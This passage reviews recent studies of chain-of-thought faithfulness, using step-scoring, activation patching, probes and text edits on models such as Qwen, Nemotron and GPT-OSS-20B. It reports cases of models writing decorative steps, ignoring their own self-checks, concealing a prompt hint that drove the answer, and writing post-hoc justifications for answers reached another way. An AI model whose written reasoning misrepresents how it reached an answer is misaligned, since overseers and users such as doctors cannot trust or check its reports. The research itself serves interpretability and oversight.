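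### A score for every step

Most early tests judged whole chains. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure how much each step contributes. They stop the chain right after a step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer that the model reached with its full chain. Then they slightly change the numbers in that step and measure the probability again. They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

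score = ½ × (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose that changing a step lowers the probability from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are not. The score is (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16. The first comparison alone would make the step look useless, because the earlier steps already contained most of the information needed to reach the answer.

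The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, which means its average effect is at most half a percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. Some were self-checks, in which the model appeared to verify its work but would have given the same answer whatever the result of the check.

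These shares probably include steps that matter. The measurement stops the chain right after a step, so it shows whether the step helps the model answer immediately. The third line of a forty-line solution may calculate a value that everything else depends on, but a model that has to answer at that point may have almost no chance of being right with or without that line, so the line would score close to zero. This could also be why later steps scored higher on average.

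When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains, the model kept most of its accuracy, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy. However, a finished chain often repeats earlier results, so a step can be safe to delete even if the model needed it to write the steps that followed.

A training experiment gives better evidence that some steps are unnecessary, because the model had to write the shorter chains itself. After training on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still got 88% of its MATH problems right, and its average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488. That is a reduction of a third, although the paper reports 66%.

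The researchers could also make a model use a step it had been ignoring. They took the difference between the average activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations at a chosen step. In some problems, a model had written a correct self-check but ignored it and followed earlier wrong numbers. Adding the difference corrected about 51% of these answers at the layer where it worked best.

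### How a model learns to skip its own step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, watched small models stop using their written steps during training. They trained three-layer transformers on lines such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The expression in the middle is the written step. Suppose someone changes it to 20 − 19. A model using stepwise reasoning answers only from the written step and gives 1, while a model using skip-step reasoning answers only from the original question and gives 96. Without the edit, both methods produce the same line.

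The researchers added random errors to the questions and the written steps in the training data but kept the final answers correct. The balance of errors between the questions and the steps determined which method the model learned.

| Questions with errors | Written steps with errors | What the model learned, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Stepwise reasoning |
| 10% | 10% | Stepwise reasoning, then a mixture |
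| 1% | 10% | Stepwise reasoning, then a mixture, then skip-step reasoning |

In the mixed stage, the model compared the question with the step. If both led to the same answer, it gave that answer. Otherwise, its answer was almost random. Wang and colleagues see this as a simple form of self-checking that nobody had trained the model to do.

When the data contained no errors, the models learned to use the written step, even though computing the answer directly from the question would also have worked perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to learn simpler rules, because getting the answer from the step takes one operation and getting it from the question takes two. In support of this, models trained on questions with three operations tolerated more errors in the written steps before they began to skip those steps.

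If large models learn in a similar way, they should rely on written steps when the direct calculation is hard and skip them when it is easy. The addition results from Lanham and colleagues fit this prediction. But the networks in this experiment wrote only one step and learned by imitating examples, so their results don't show what reinforcement learning does to a long chain.

### Two paths from the question to the answer

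In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) represent the same choice as a diagram with a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, the information that decides the answer travels along P → C → A. A shortcut adds a direct arrow, P → A. They require three things of a faithful chain.

A chain is sufficient if someone who reads only the chain can tell what the answer will be. This means that H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer given the chain, is low. The researchers estimate this uncertainty with a separate language model that reads the chain and predicts the answer.

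A chain is complete if the prompt reveals nothing more about the answer once you have read the chain:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≈ 0

Suppose a chain leaves two answers equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If a hint in the prompt then determines which answer is chosen, the prompt has supplied one bit that the chain left out.

A chain is necessary if changing it changes the answer. This can't be determined from the text alone, so researchers blocked attention from the answer to the chain and measured how much the answer's probabilities shifted. They also compared the answer's sensitivity to tiny changes in the chain with its sensitivity to tiny changes elsewhere in the text.

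Jia and colleagues checked these measures on questions where a hint had changed a model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen to score as more faithful. It did on sufficiency and the sensitivity measures, but blocking the chain affected Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. They concluded that the blocking measure is unreliable by itself.

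That conclusion may underrate the measure. A model can acknowledge a hint in its chain and still take the answer directly from the prompt, where the hint also appears. Blocking the chain would then make little difference, and the measure would correctly reflect that. With only two models to rank, a useless measure would also have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

### One lookup problem from start to finish

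Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested steps by changing a model's activations without changing its text. Their problems are chains of two to six lookups among invented names, so the model can't recall the answers from training. The following three-step problem is invented in the same style. The prompt contains these facts, along with others that don't matter:

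- The guide of Zorl is Brenk.
- The rival of Brenk is Tavo.
- The neighbor of Tavo is Mib.
- The neighbor of Fenn is Lurp.

The model has to find the neighbor of the rival of the guide of Zorl. It writes "Step 1: Brenk", "Step 2: Tavo", "Step 3: Mib" and "Answer: Mib".

To test step 2, the researchers make a second prompt in which the rival of Brenk is Fenn. The model writes "Fenn" at step 2 and answers "Lurp". They save the activations at "Fenn". They return to the original prompt, let the model write as far as "Tavo", and replace the activations at that word with the saved ones. The written word is still "Tavo", but from the chosen layer up, the network has the activations for "Fenn". The model then continues on its own.

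| Run | Fact in the prompt | Word at step 2 | Activations at step 2 | Answer if the step carries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tavo | Tavo | Tavo | Mib |
| Second prompt | Fenn | Fenn | Fenn | Lurp |
| Patched | Tavo | Tavo | Fenn, from the chosen layer up | Lurp |
| Edited text | Tavo | Fenn | Fenn | Lurp |

Only "Lurp" counts as a success. If the model answers "Mib", it reached that answer without using the patched content of step 2. Any other answer means the patch disturbed the calculation, which could happen even if the step had no role. Earlier patching studies often measured only how much performance dropped, which could happen either because the model used the step or because the patch caused a general disturbance.

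With Qwen3-4B, patching at layer 8 produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. Four controls help to interpret this figure:

- Patching the same activations into a random position produced the predicted answer in 11.3% of cases.
- Patching after the model had answered never changed the answer.
- Patching in a name from an unrelated problem made the model give that name in 1% to 15% of cases.
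- Patching the fact in the prompt, then letting the model write the whole chain again, produced the predicted answer in 83% of cases.

#### Does editing the text overstate the effect?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran the ordinary test on the same problems, replacing the written "Tavo" with "Fenn" and deleting everything after it. This produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Among matched cases, the answer changed only after the text edit in 111 and only after the patch in 14. They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model uses its steps, especially on two-step problems, where the gap between the two tests was 20 points.

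But the patch may understate how much the model uses the written step. The activations for "Tavo" remain below layer 8, where the model can still get the original name when it processes later words. Patching the prompt, as a control, also succeeded only 83% of the time, so even a step the model always used might not reach 100%. These limits of patching could explain part of the 11-point gap.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps as the problems got longer. Its rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. This is surprising because a weaker model should need its written steps more on longer problems. The study doesn't explain how the model reached the right answer in the other cases. Original runs were usable only if both the answer and the format were correct, which left 120 of 250 for the smaller model, compared with 224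 for the larger one. The six-lookup figure may rest on few problems.

All the problems were simple lookups, and both models were small and from the same family, so the rates may not hold for mathematics or code. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their chains, but the difference between these two models was the opposite. The tasks probably explain this, because a larger model can often answer a school science question directly, while six lookups among invented names are hard to do in one pass.

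### Values that appear as the model writes

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) also looked inside models to find out when each intermediate value becomes available. A typical problem gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asks for A. The models write that B is 5 and then that A is 6.

The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable's value from the activations at one layer and position. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, the best probe identified A only 18% of the time and B about half the time. While the model wrote, probes for both values became nearly perfect. Eight other models showed the same pattern. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't need, no probe identified its value more than 44% of the time, so the model seems not to have fully computed it.

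To test whether the model used these values, Kudo and colleagues also patched activations from one problem into another. Patching them at the written steps changed Qwen2.5-7B's final answer, while patching them at the question had little effect. The model mostly used the most recent mention of a value. To calculate A, for example, it relied on the line giving B as 5, not on the original equation for B.

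The researchers conclude that the chains faithfully reflect the computation. The evidence is good for these problems, but the setup encouraged faithful chains. Every prompt included three solved examples in the required format, and the models solved almost every problem. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not hold for questions simple enough to answer without a chain. Even on these problems, the probes could partly read B before the chain began, so some of the calculation may have started by then.

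### When the edit changes how the model works

Barez and colleagues point out that editing a step can change the answer even if the original step had no role in producing it, because the edited chain is unlike anything the model normally writes.

A model may also detect an error and stop relying on the step that contains it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Schrödinger's CoT* with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model wrote out sums of two three-digit numbers, and the researchers changed one digit in a step. The next result matched the changed digit only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the total from the previous line, it gave the original total about half the time.

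The researchers then let the model continue freely and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand.

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added a step that made the error harmless | 10.0% |
| Ignored the error and gave the right answer | 13.3% |

In one case, the model was adding 252 and 175, and the researchers changed the 100 in its first step to 500. The model then wrote "252 + 500 − 325" and arrived at the correct answer, 427. Choosing 325 requires already having the total or the number to be added, so this line looks like a justification for an answer the model had reached another way.

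The result is harder to interpret when the model openly corrects a false step. A model that depends on its steps would generally need to correct the false one to reach the right answer, but a model that already has the answer may also correct a step that conflicts with it.

Kang and colleagues found evidence that editing a step's text changes how the model reaches its answer. When they changed the step's activations at a middle layer instead, the model followed the false value much more often. They suggest that the early layers detect an error and direct later layers away from it, and that a change at a middle layer happens after those early layers have run. The effect was clearest for one step of the addition and weaker for most others. If they are right, a step can carry the answer in an ordinary run but stop carrying it when someone edits its text.

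Editing the text made the steps look less important than patching did for three-digit addition, but more important for lookups. This is probably because GPT-OSS-20B can easily detect and recompute a wrong sum, while checking an invented name requires going back to the list of facts. So neither method gives a reliable upper or lower limit on how much the steps matter for every task.

#### Scores that depend on how a test counts corrections

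In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a larger test with 7,186 problems and 12 open reasoning models. They started each model's chain with flawed reasoning that led to a wrong answer, then let the model continue. To count as faithful, a model had to stay consistent from its reasoning to its answer, both with and without the flawed text, and the flawed text had to change either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. A model could change its position if it explained why. By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent.

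Their formula counts an output as unfaithful if the model spots the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original conclusion. Neither the conclusion nor the answer has changed, so the output fails the test even though the reader can see what happened. Most failures had a different cause, so these cases don't account for the result, but the 49.7% is not the share of chains that misdescribe a computation.

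Big companies' closed models are harder to test. Some use signatures to detect changes to their reasoning, and if researchers paste flawed reasoning into a conversation, the models often treat it as something the user wrote. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini tested eleven leading models by adding wrong arithmetic, reversed logic or false facts, or by deleting steps. In about a fifth of the trials, the answer stayed the same even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. The model had therefore read the edit in these trials, but it may have kept its answer because it treated the edit as unreliable.

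#### Several routes to the same answer

Even if the model doesn't detect the edit, a test can miss a step's role when the model has other ways to reach the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of √144. A model may retrieve the answer 12 from memory, calculate it, and match the problem to a similar one, all at once. If one route fails, another can take over, which researchers call the Hydra effect. Deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" might then leave the answer unchanged, even though the line contributed to it when present.

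Changing two routes to the answer at once can reveal this. Zhao and colleagues do so within the text by also altering the earlier steps. Their method doesn't block the routes inside the network, so a model that has memorized √144 would still answer 12.

### Four requirements for a faithful chain

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues set out four requirements that a chain must meet to count as a faithful explanation:

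- **Causal relevance.** Each step has to matter. If you can replace a statement with its opposite and get the same answer, the statement is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion has to come from the stated reasoning, not from another motive that the reasoning covers up.
- **Completeness.** The chain has to include every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning has to follow proper standards, such as the rules of logic.

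Editing and patching can test relevance and dependence. They can't establish completeness, because an unmentioned hint may affect the answer even when every written step does too. Soundness fits poorly with the other three requirements, because a model that accurately writes down its bad reasoning has still given a faithful account of it. Barez and colleagues recognize this and say soundness is not strictly required, but they also describe the four requirements as jointly necessary.

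They argue that chains often fail these requirements and that researchers trust them anyway. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain accurately describing the model's computation. The share was higher among medical papers, at 14 of 35. They recommend that anyone who presents a chain as an explanation also test it and report the results.

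One objection is that an incomplete or even inaccurate account can still be useful. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that makes a correct diagnosis by copying from a similar case in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the explanation to check the diagnosis. But the explanation doesn't show how the model reached the diagnosis, so the doctor could not tell that the model might fail on a patient who only resembles the earlier case.

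The objection is stronger for a chain whose steps do affect the answer but which leaves something out. Barez and colleagues accept that such a chain is partly transparent, and describe some chains that omit a shortcut as "lossy, not false". Zaman and Srivastava use a measure that is much weaker than the four requirements, in which they replace the whole chain with three dots and count the chain as faithful if the answer changes. A chain that passes this test must have had some effect on the answer, but it can still have many useless steps and important omissions.

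A partial account of a model's reasoning can help a reader find errors, but it can't rule out other influences on the answer. A doctor who notices that the model based a diagnosis on a blood test result it wrote down wrongly has good reason to ask for a new diagnosis. But even if the doctor finds no error, something missing from the chain could still have decided the diagnosis.
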